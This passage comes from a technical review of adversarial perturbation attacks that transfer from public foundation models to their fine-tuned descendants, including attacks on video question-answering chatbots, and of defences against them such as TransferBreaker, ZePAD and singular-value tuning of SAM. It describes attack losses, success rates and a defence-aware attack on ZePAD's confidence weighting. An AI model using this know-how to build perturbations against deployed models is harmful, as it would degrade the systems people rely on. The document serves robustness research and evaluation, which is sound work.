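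Zheng and colleagues also found that, at layer 8, a fine-tuned model and its ancestor gave more similar features for perturbed images than for clean ones. They take this to mean that fine-tuning preserves the weakness, but it could also mean that both models give similar, uninformative features for any badly corrupted image. Repeating the comparison with random noise of the same size could check this.

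For tasks other than classification, the results conflict. Zheng and colleagues attacked a segmentation model fine-tuned from an MAE encoder on ADE20k, and found that DTA cut mean overlap with the true regions from 48.1 to 15.5, while lifting cut it to 17.5. In the original lifting experiments, which also used an MAE transformer fine-tuned on ADE20k, the score stayed above 39. Differences in the attack regions or in how the perturbation was trained might explain this, but neither set of experiments shows whether they do. On object detection, DTA and lifting were again almost equal, lowering average precision from 51.5 to 35.6 and 35.7 respectively.

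Attacking a public model sometimes does little damage to a model fine-tuned from it. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, and tested the perturbed images on DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it. With a budget of 8, the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 46.2% to 0.1%, while DenseCLIP's average precision fell only from 24.0 to 20.3. The reverse attack also transferred poorly, reducing DenseCLIP's average precision to zero but CLIP's share only to 42.1%.

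Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different gradients of the two tasks. The choice of loss probably contributed, because the attacks they computed on CLIP alone targeted how it matches images with captions, whereas a detector has to identify and locate objects in the image. An attack on the intermediate features that the two models share might have transferred better. The result shows that an attack can fail to transfer even when the models have a common ancestor and the surrogate fails completely.

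### The video foundation model study

Lu and colleagues extended this kind of attack to video foundation models, large public models that turn a clip into features. Their theorem repeats Proposition 1 for a fine-tuned encoder and adds a formula for an unchanged encoder with a new head, written as a public head plus a correction. If $H_g$ is the correction's Jacobian and $J_E$ the encoder's, the deviation is

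$$g_v-\hat g_s=\nabla\mathcal{L}(y_\tau)\,H_g\,J_E$$

This has no higher-order terms, since only one module has changed, and both models have the same activations up to the head. Like Proposition 1, it uses the victim's outer gradient for both models.

The formula also compares the victim with an attack that nobody in the study ran. The attacker has no public head to work with and maximises a loss on the encoder's features, and the gradient of that loss is identical in the two models. A more useful statement needs no public head. If $G$ is the Jacobian of the victim's head and $d$ the change in the features, a small $d$ changes the victim's output by about $Gd$. The attacker can compute $d$ but knows nothing about $G$. Suppose one treats the entries of $G$ as independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. For a head with $r$ outputs,

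$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Gd\|_2^2=r\,s^2\,\|d\|_2^2$$

so the attacker's best bet is to make the feature distance as large as possible. To do better, the attacker has to guess which directions real heads respond to.

The loss that Lu and colleagues built may do exactly that, although they present it as a remedy for mismatched gradients. Their Transferable Video Attack (TVA) maximises the sum of three terms. One is the L1 feature distance. Another is a temporal term, the average of $1-\cos(z'_t,z'_{t+1})$ over neighbouring frames, where $z'_t$ is the feature vector of perturbed frame $t$. It grows as neighbouring frames become less alike. The remaining term is contrastive and has two halves, one of which is

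$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z'_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z'_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of clean frame $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The other half swaps the roles of clean and perturbed frames. Lu and colleagues describe the term as aligning each perturbed frame with its clean version, which is what minimising it would do. Since the attack maximises it, the perturbed frame moves away from its own clean version and towards other frames, in the direction

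$$\sum_j q_j z_j - z_i$$

where the weights $q_j$ are larger for frames that already resemble the perturbed one. With the temperature of 0.01 that they used for action detection, a frame whose dot product is larger by only 0.02 gets a weight $e^2\approx7.4$ times as large, so the pull comes mainly from the nearest frames. A head that has to decide when an action starts and stops must respond to differences between frames, so these are plausible directions in which to do damage.

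They justify using both halves with a second theorem, according to which the half with clean frames as anchors only pushes a perturbed frame away from its own clean version. The derivation omits the denominators for the other clean frames, where each perturbed frame also appears. Those terms pull the perturbed frame towards the other clean frames. Both halves therefore use the other frames, but they weight them differently, so their gradients still differ.

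Lu and colleagues attacked four systems that find actions in long videos. Three used an unchanged public encoder, and AdaTAD used a fine-tuned one, a comparison that the work on SAM lacked. The table shows average precision on the THUMOS14 dataset for attacks using four steps of MI-FGSM and a budget of 8. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Loss | ActionFormer (unchanged encoder) | TriDet (unchanged) | DyFaDet (unchanged) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
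| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 50.40 | 49.85 | 49.85 | 53.17 |
| L1 distance | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 |
| L1 and temporal | 5.46 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 17.91 |
| L1 and contrastive | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 4.84 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 |

Against the plain feature distance attack, AdaTAD kept almost three times as much precision as the other three systems. All four systems handled the same videos, so unfamiliar images can't explain the difference. The weight change probably does, though AdaTAD's detector also differs from the others.

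The contrastive term produced nearly all of TVA's gain, and the temporal term very little. The contrastive term made the attack on AdaTAD much stronger, but it also nearly wiped out the performance of the three systems with unchanged encoders, where there was no weight change to withstand. It therefore seems to be better at damaging features in general, and its success on AdaTAD isn't evidence that it corrects the deviation caused by fine-tuning. Random variation is too small to explain the gap between TVA and MI-FGSM on AdaTAD. Over three seeds on a subset of the videos, AdaTAD scored 4.50 under TVA and 16.78 under MI-FGSM, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 1.78.

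The gains were less consistent on video question-answering chatbots with unchanged encoders. On MVBench's 20 tasks, TVA flipped 42.1% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, compared with 29.5% for the best rival. On LLaVA-NeXT, which has a different public encoder, the figures were 52.8% and 51.5%. Lu and colleagues also report success rates of 48.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 mini with a budget of 16. Nothing indicates that either model derives from the surrogate, so these two rates measure ordinary transfer.

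The researchers did not compare their attack with $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, even though three of them had worked on it. BSR, the strongest rival attack on the medical and shadow versions of SAM, barely affected the action detectors and left AdaTAD at 52.50, so a ranking of attacks on versions of SAM evidently doesn't carry over to video.

### Steering the victim towards a chosen image

All of these attacks accept any wrong output. In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, aimed for a particular one. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's task can't name a target label, so they use a "threat image" $x_t$ instead. A generator network produces a perturbation for each image that gives it nearly the same features as the threat image:

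$$\min\;\;2\,\|E_s(x+\delta)-E_s(x_t)\|_2+\|\delta\|_2$$

If the features matched exactly and the encoder were unchanged, any head would give both images the same output, and the attacker wouldn't need to know what that output was.

With unchanged encoders, the attack worked well when the generator had trained on images like the victim's. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 steered CIFAR-10 images to the threat image's class almost every time. With images of animals from another dataset, it succeeded only 61% of the time on average, and 21% for one encoder. The attack also needed a perturbation tailored to each image. A single perturbation for all animal images succeeded 9% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the generator.

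Lei and colleagues then let the owner fine-tune the encoder on STL10. The attack's success rate stayed above 99% on average for five encoders and fell from nearly 100% when frozen to 84% for the sixth. They attribute the high rates to the encoder's weights hardly moving during fine-tuning, but they don't report how far the weights moved. They tested only six of their ten encoders this way, leaving out the four with the lowest success rates on STL10 before fine-tuning, one of which was at 69%.

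Another of their experiments makes survival under fine-tuning look less remarkable. Perturbations computed on one encoder also steered eight others, each pre-trained with a different method. The success rate averaged 81% and ranged from 20% to nearly 100%. If the attack can often control a separately trained encoder, controlling a lightly fine-tuned copy is weak evidence of resistance to weight changes. All of these encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Lei and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget. The parameter learning attack had a much harder task, because it had to make a fine-tuned model produce a specific sentence, whereas here the victim model only has to choose one of ten classes.

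The best loss also differed from those in the other attacks. Plain Euclidean distance succeeded in almost every case. Cosine distance, which DTA depends on, gave either 100% or 0% success for several encoders, and a contrastive loss, the main source of TVA's gains, did no better than chance. Moving features away from their original position is a different problem from moving them to a chosen point, so a loss that transfers well for one may be useless for the other.

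### Separating persistent features from gradient robustness

$\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ belongs partly to this family, because on average it rewards damage to every layer. Zheng and colleagues found that attacking all layers at once without noise did about as well as DTA on fully fine-tuned DINO and AugReg models, though worse on MAE models. High transfer after fine-tuning therefore doesn't require simulated weight changes. Nobody appears to have compared $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ with the same multi-layer loss without noise, so it is still unclear whether the noise adds anything.

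The comparison would take little compute. Averaging the squared loss over many noise draws at each step, instead of using one, removes the noise but keeps the same layers and their weights, which depend on the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. Every run should start from small random noise, not from UMI, and the experimenter should try several values of $\sigma$ for both versions. Otherwise the noise-free loss might do worse only because its layers had the wrong weights. Comparing both with plain feature distance at the final layer would show how much the intermediate layers contribute.

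The victims should include the medical model with its LoRA updates, a version with SAM's encoder frozen, and a fully fine-tuned one. If the noise works by imitating weight changes, $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ should beat the noise-free loss on the two models with changed encoders and have no advantage on the frozen one. An equal advantage on all three would mean that noise helps for some reason unrelated to fine-tuning. If the noise-free loss matched $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ on every victim and both beat final-layer distance, the gain would come from attacking many layers, and an attacker might do even better by choosing the layers as DTA does. Shallow layers would be the natural ones to try first because SAM's encoder started from MAE pre-training, although its later training on masks may have changed which layers are most vulnerable.

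## Fine-tuning designed to break the transfer

Most of the victim models so far were fine-tuned only for their owners' tasks. An owner who expects attacks through the public model can also download it, compute the same perturbations as the attacker, and train the private copy to give correct answers despite them. Such training had already greatly weakened low-level layer lifting. Newer defences target inherited weaknesses more directly and greatly reduce the damage from ordinary transfer attacks, but the papers that introduce them report no tests against $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ or the parameter learning attack.

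### Why the direction of the weight change matters

Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes perturbations on the private model itself and recomputes them as the model changes. To first order, with a limit of $\epsilon$ on each input value, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_v(x)+\epsilon\sum_j|g_{v,j}|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the victim's task loss and $g_v$ its gradient. This shrinks every entry of the gradient, whichever way the attacker might push. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, propose computing the perturbations on the frozen public model instead. The objective then becomes

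$$\mathcal{L}_v(x)+\epsilon\sum_j\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,j})\,g_{v,j}$$

The sum is now the gain from a transferred sign step, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves to chance.

This objective is easier to satisfy but protects against fewer attacks. Suppose the input has two values and the surrogate's gradient is positive for both. The owner can bring the transferred gain to zero by training the victim's gradient to either (0, 0) or (0.5, −0.5). With (0.5, −0.5), an attacker who raises the first value and lowers the second still gains 1.0 per unit of step size.

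A defender's weight change also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in direction, not just size. It follows the gradient that lowers the loss under the perturbation, which is the worst-case direction that the parameter learning attack is designed to withstand. A random change of the same size would typically affect any one perturbation far less.

Nafez and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned two speech recognition models on recordings of the Polish parliament, then attacked them with perturbations computed on the public models they were fine-tuned from. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the models' error under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. On a different set of Polish recordings, four passes over 30 hours of audio that included the attacker's perturbations cut one model's error under attack from 86.7% to 22.4%.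 They did not report how far the weights moved in either case, so the comparison does not control for the size of the change.

### How TransferBreaker mixes two gradients

TransferBreaker protects speech recognition models, whose usual score is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=100\cdot\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the model substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. A model that inserts many words can score above 100. The attacker adds noise with about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, and chooses it to raise the public model's transcription loss. This is easier than attacking a descendant of SAM, because the attacker knows the victim's task and can use the task loss.

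Nafez and colleagues describe the weaknesses they want to remove with sets. Let $V_b(x)$ contain the perturbations of clip $x$ that harm the base model, and $V_t(x)$ those that harm the fine-tuned target. The "fundamental" perturbations $V_F(x)$ are those whose effect on the base model persists after fine-tuning, so

$$V_F(x)\subseteq V_b(x)\cap V_t(x)$$

The intersection can be larger than $V_F$ because some perturbations may harm both models only through a weakness specific to that pair. The definition of $V_F$ doesn't specify which kinds of fine-tuning a perturbation must survive. $V_F$ may well be empty if a perturbation must survive every kind, since a model's owner could train against any given perturbation. If surviving ordinary fine-tuning is enough, a perturbation in $V_F$ may not harm a defended model. The definition motivates the method but gives no way to measure its success,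 and Nafez and colleagues claim only that their training favours perturbations in $V_F$.

To find them, the defence runs a momentum attack on both models at once. At step $j$ of $n$, it updates the running gradient by

$$m_{j+1}=\mu m_j+(1-\omega_j)\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1}+\omega_j\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1},\qquad \omega_j=\gamma\,\frac{j+1}{n}$$

where $g_b$ and $g_t$ are the base and target gradients. With $\gamma=0.5$ and ten steps, the target's weight rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The sign of $m_{j+1}$ then sets the direction of the step.

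Adding two gradients doesn't guarantee a perturbation that harms both models, because the sum follows the larger gradient where the two point in opposite directions. In practice, the combined gradients did produce perturbations that harmed both. Nafez and colleagues tested them in Polish on Whisper Medium, a public speech model, and on a copy already trained against base-model perturbations. The error was 70.0% on the public model and 63.3% on the copy, compared with 118.1% and 22.4% for perturbations from the base model alone.

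Each training step uses either a mixed perturbation or a base-model one, chosen at random with equal probability. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f_t(x),y)+4\,\mathcal{L}(f_t(x+\delta),y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

where $y$ is the correct transcript, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the encoder features of the target and base models, and $d$ is the number of feature values. The last term pulls the target's features for the perturbed clip towards the base model's features for the clean one. It therefore opposes roughly what a feature-distance attack tries to achieve.

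### What TransferBreaker gained and what it cost

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the attack raised the error of ordinarily fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Standard adversarial fine-tuning reduced the error under attack to 42.8%, and TransferBreaker reduced it to 27.8%. Both defences raised the error on clean speech, to 20.3% and 18.9% respectively. TransferBreaker's increase was 2.5 points, or about 15% more errors than ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the length of standard adversarial fine-tuning hardly helped, so too little training doesn't explain why it did worse than TransferBreaker.

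Another test involved an attacker who has the public model and knows the TransferBreaker procedure but lacks the victim's weights and training data. The attacker runs the procedure on other recordings, here audiobooks, and computes perturbations on the resulting imitation of the victim's model. The table gives word error rates averaged over the six combinations of model and language in this test.

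| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack through the public model | Attack through an imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | Not reported |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on base-model perturbations gave the best protection against the attack used in training and the worst against the imitation. One would expect this if the training had partly rotated the victim's gradient away from the public model's instead of shrinking it. Mixing in the target's gradient removed much of the weakness against the imitation.

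TransferBreaker's lead over standard adversarial fine-tuning fell from 13.6 points to 1.9 when the attacker used an imitation of the defence. A lead that small may not be reliable, since Nafez and colleagues report no error bars. They also don't make clear whether the attacker imitated each defence with its own procedure or used TransferBreaker for all of them. Using TransferBreaker for all of them would have made the test easier for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

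More knowledge helped the attacker further. On four of the combinations, TransferBreaker's error averaged 25.9% when the attacker used the public model and 44.6% when the attacker used the audiobook imitation. It rose to 49.1% with an imitation trained on the victim's own data, and to 57.8% with access to the victim's weights. Standard adversarial fine-tuning had an error of 57.6% in the last case, so TransferBreaker's advantage disappears once the attacker has the weights.

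The choice of attack mattered less. Nafez and colleagues ran eight attacks on the public model, including a version of the intermediate-level attack that pushes the encoder's final features. On Whisper Medium in Portuguese, the attack behind their main results was the second weakest, with an error of 21.7%, but the strongest reached only 25.3%. MI-CWA, which attacks six training checkpoints of the imitation at once, is the closest of their tests to simulating weight changes. In Polish, it raised the error by about two points over attacking a single imitation, but used roughly twelve times the gradient computation. This small gain is mildly encouraging for the defence, although checkpoints from a single training run may be too similar to represent the differences between an imitation and the real victim.

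### Gen-AF and the zero-sacrifice defence

Work on image encoders began with a different problem. Adversarial fine-tuning can destroy what made the public encoder useful. Gen-AF, a 2024 defence by Zhou and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains on perturbed images, with a learning rate fifty times lower for the encoder than for the new classifier, and penalises changes in how similar the images' features are to one another.

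The second stage recovers some clean accuracy by retraining only the layers that contribute least to robustness. To find them, Gen-AF changes one layer's weights at a time in the most damaging direction and records how much the loss on perturbed images rises:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\|\le\gamma\|\theta^{(i)}\|}\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta+\Delta\theta^{(i)})-\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta)$$

It then trains the least sensitive 20% of layers on clean images and freezes the rest. The defender finds which layers are safe to alter by using the worst-case weight change, which attackers use to make perturbations last.

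Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on ten encoders and six datasets against five universal attacks, including low-level layer lifting and AdvEncoder. The results were often good but uneven. An encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR averaged 82.7% accuracy under the lifting attack. With NNCLR pre-training, accuracy on one dataset fell from 84.4% on clean images to 14.2% under the same attack. The attackers differed in what they knew about the public encoder and its training data, but none adapted to Gen-AF.

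In 2026, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, set out to avoid both the loss of clean accuracy and the need to repeat adversarial training for every task. Their defence, ZePAD, combines two different public encoders, both adversarially fine-tuned, with a third encoder that the owner trains on clean images only. Each has its own classifier. If classifier $i$ gives its top answer a probability of $m_i$, its vote has a weight proportional to

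$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on clean images and the other two on perturbed ones.

The encoders were tuned on CIFAR-10 and then used on five other datasets to test whether one round of adversarial tuning carries over to new tasks. The attack was AdvEncoder with a budget of 10. The table shows accuracy averaged over eleven public encoders.

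| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL10 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Animals | 88.5% | 92.1% | 54.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 83.3% | 17.2% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1% | 65.3% | 33.2% | 51.3% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 77.1% | 13.1% | 59.5% |

The protection carries over, though the attack still lowers ZePAD's accuracy by 12 to 28 points. Larger perturbations lower it further. In a test on CIFAR-10 itself, accuracy under attack fell from 79.5% at a perturbation budget of 10 to 57.8% at a budget of 16.

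The claim of "zero sacrifice" depends on a weak baseline, which appears to be a single frozen encoder with a new classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which used encoders from the same public library, ordinary training averaged 94.9% accuracy on traffic signs. ZePAD reaches 94.5% if its adversarial tuning also uses traffic signs, but if the tuning uses CIFAR-10, as in the table, it falls almost 12 points short of ordinary training. When Lei and colleagues compared ZePAD with a baseline that apparently combined two public encoders, ZePAD's average clean accuracy was slightly lower on three of six datasets.

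They also seem to overstate how much Gen-AF reduces clean accuracy, which they say falls from 81.99% to 68.69%. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the 81.99% is for an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the 68.69% is for one pre-trained on ImageNet. With Gen-AF, the CIFAR-10 encoder scored 82.14%, and the ImageNet encoder improved from 62.81% to 68.69%.

Much of ZePAD's robustness comes from using several encoders. In an ablation on animal images, one undefended encoder scored 35.5% under attack, three encoders without adversarial tuning scored 59.4%, and the full defence scored 74.7%. A perturbation computed on one encoder has less effect on the others, but an attacker who knew about all three could target them together. Confidence weighting contributed little, scoring 77.7% under attack in another test, compared with 75.8% for a plain average.

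The weighting could even help an attacker who knows about it, because a confident wrong answer counts as much as a confident right one. Suppose the attacker makes the clean encoder predict a wrong class with 99% confidence, while the other two each predict the right class with 60% confidence. The clean encoder then gets 73% of the weight, so the wrong class wins. The attacker would need an imitation of the clean encoder, since the owner keeps it private, but TransferBreaker's tests show that imitations can work.

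Lei and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Their "white-box" attacker knows which two public encoders the defence uses, but apparently not the encoders' weights after adversarial tuning, and doesn't attack the combined vote. Against this attacker, ZePAD's average accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 89.1% across six datasets.

### Changing 512 numbers in SAM

Long and colleagues defended SAM with a far smaller weight change. They froze the whole model except the convolutional stage at the end of the image encoder, and split each weight matrix there into three factors:

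$$W=UPV^\top$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$ are directions in the layer's input and output. $P$ is diagonal. Its entries, the singular values, set how strongly the layer passes each input direction on to the matching output direction. The defence trains only these 512 values, using perturbed images from VOC, a standard photograph collection, paired with the correct masks. The table gives overlap with the true masks, where 100 is perfect. SA-1B is SAM's training set.

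| Test | VOC, original SAM | VOC, defended | SA-1B, original SAM | SA-1B, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, click prompts | 53.5 | 71.3 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| Clean, box prompts | 87.1 | 80.9 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| Click-prompt attack | 29.5 | 50.8 | 23.7 | 52.2 |
| Box-prompt attack | 16.9 | 39.5 | 17.2 | 41.5 |
| Cross-prompt attack | 6.4 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 36.0 |

Changing 512 of SAM's 94 million weights therefore raised every attacked score by at least 21 points, which is more evidence that the purpose of a weight change matters more than its size. But the 20-point loss on clean SA-1B images with box prompts is large. Some of the gain on VOC may also come from learning how that dataset draws its masks, since clean accuracy with clicks rose too. Training the same 512 values on clean VOC images would measure this.

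The attacks had a budget of 16. Long and colleagues describe no attacker who knew of the defence, and such an attacker would have a large advantage. Every transformer layer keeps its public weights, so a perturbation changes those layers' outputs by exactly the same amount in SAM and in the defended model. The defence can only limit how much of that change passes through the final stage. An attacker could train another 512 values on the public VOC dataset and attack the resulting copy.

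### What a fair test requires

The tests of these defences leave out most of the attacks designed for fine-tuned victims:

| Defence | Attacks tested | Loss built for weight changes | What the attacker knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransferBreaker | Eight through the public model, two through imitations | Neither $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ nor PLA; MI-CWA is the closest | In some tests, the procedure or all the weights |
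| ZePAD | Five universal attacks | None | At most, both public encoders |
| Gen-AF | The same five | None | At most, the public encoder and its training data |
| Singular values in SAM | Click-, box- and cross-prompt attacks | None | No knowledge of the defence described |

Low-level layer lifting, one of the five universal attacks, was designed to survive fine-tuning, but by targeting layers that supposedly don't change.

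Stopping an ordinary transfer attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop the others. First, the ordinary attack may already fail without the defence. MI-FGSM did far less damage than UMI-GRAT to the medical version of SAM, so testing a defence only with MI-FGSM might miss the worst damage that fine-tuned models can suffer. Second, a defence trained on one attack's perturbations may protect only against similar ones. $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ pushes pixels in different directions from a task loss or plain feature distance, and the victim's gradient may still be large in those directions.

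The defences might still hold. TransferBreaker's feature term resists changes in the encoder's output, and damage to earlier layers can affect the transcript only through that output. PLA simulates weight changes that oppose the perturbation, but these are very small, and broad retraining of LLaVA-1.5 defeated it even though the retraining wasn't designed to.

A fair test would first run $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ and a PLA-style attack on an ordinarily fine-tuned victim to confirm that they beat MI-FGSM. Without this check, their failure on the defended model would not be evidence that the defence works. The test would then run them on the defended model with the same perturbation budget and enough steps for each, and count an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. The attacks should include perturbations tailored to each input, which the tests of Gen-AF and ZePAD lack.

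The attacker should also know the defence. For each attack, they would compute the perturbation on imitations of the defended model as well as on the public model, preferably using several imitations trained with different data and random seeds. These would be realistic samples of the weight change the defender makes. A real attacker could train them, since training Whisper Medium with TransferBreaker took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card.

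The tester should also attack the defended model directly, using its own weights. If a transferred perturbation does more harm than this direct attack, the direct attack is faulty, perhaps because the defence has made the gradients uninformative without making the model robust. TransferBreaker passes this check against the imitations in its tests. Finally, the tester should repeat the defence's training with several seeds, because results from one defended model are not enough to tell whether a two-point lead is real.
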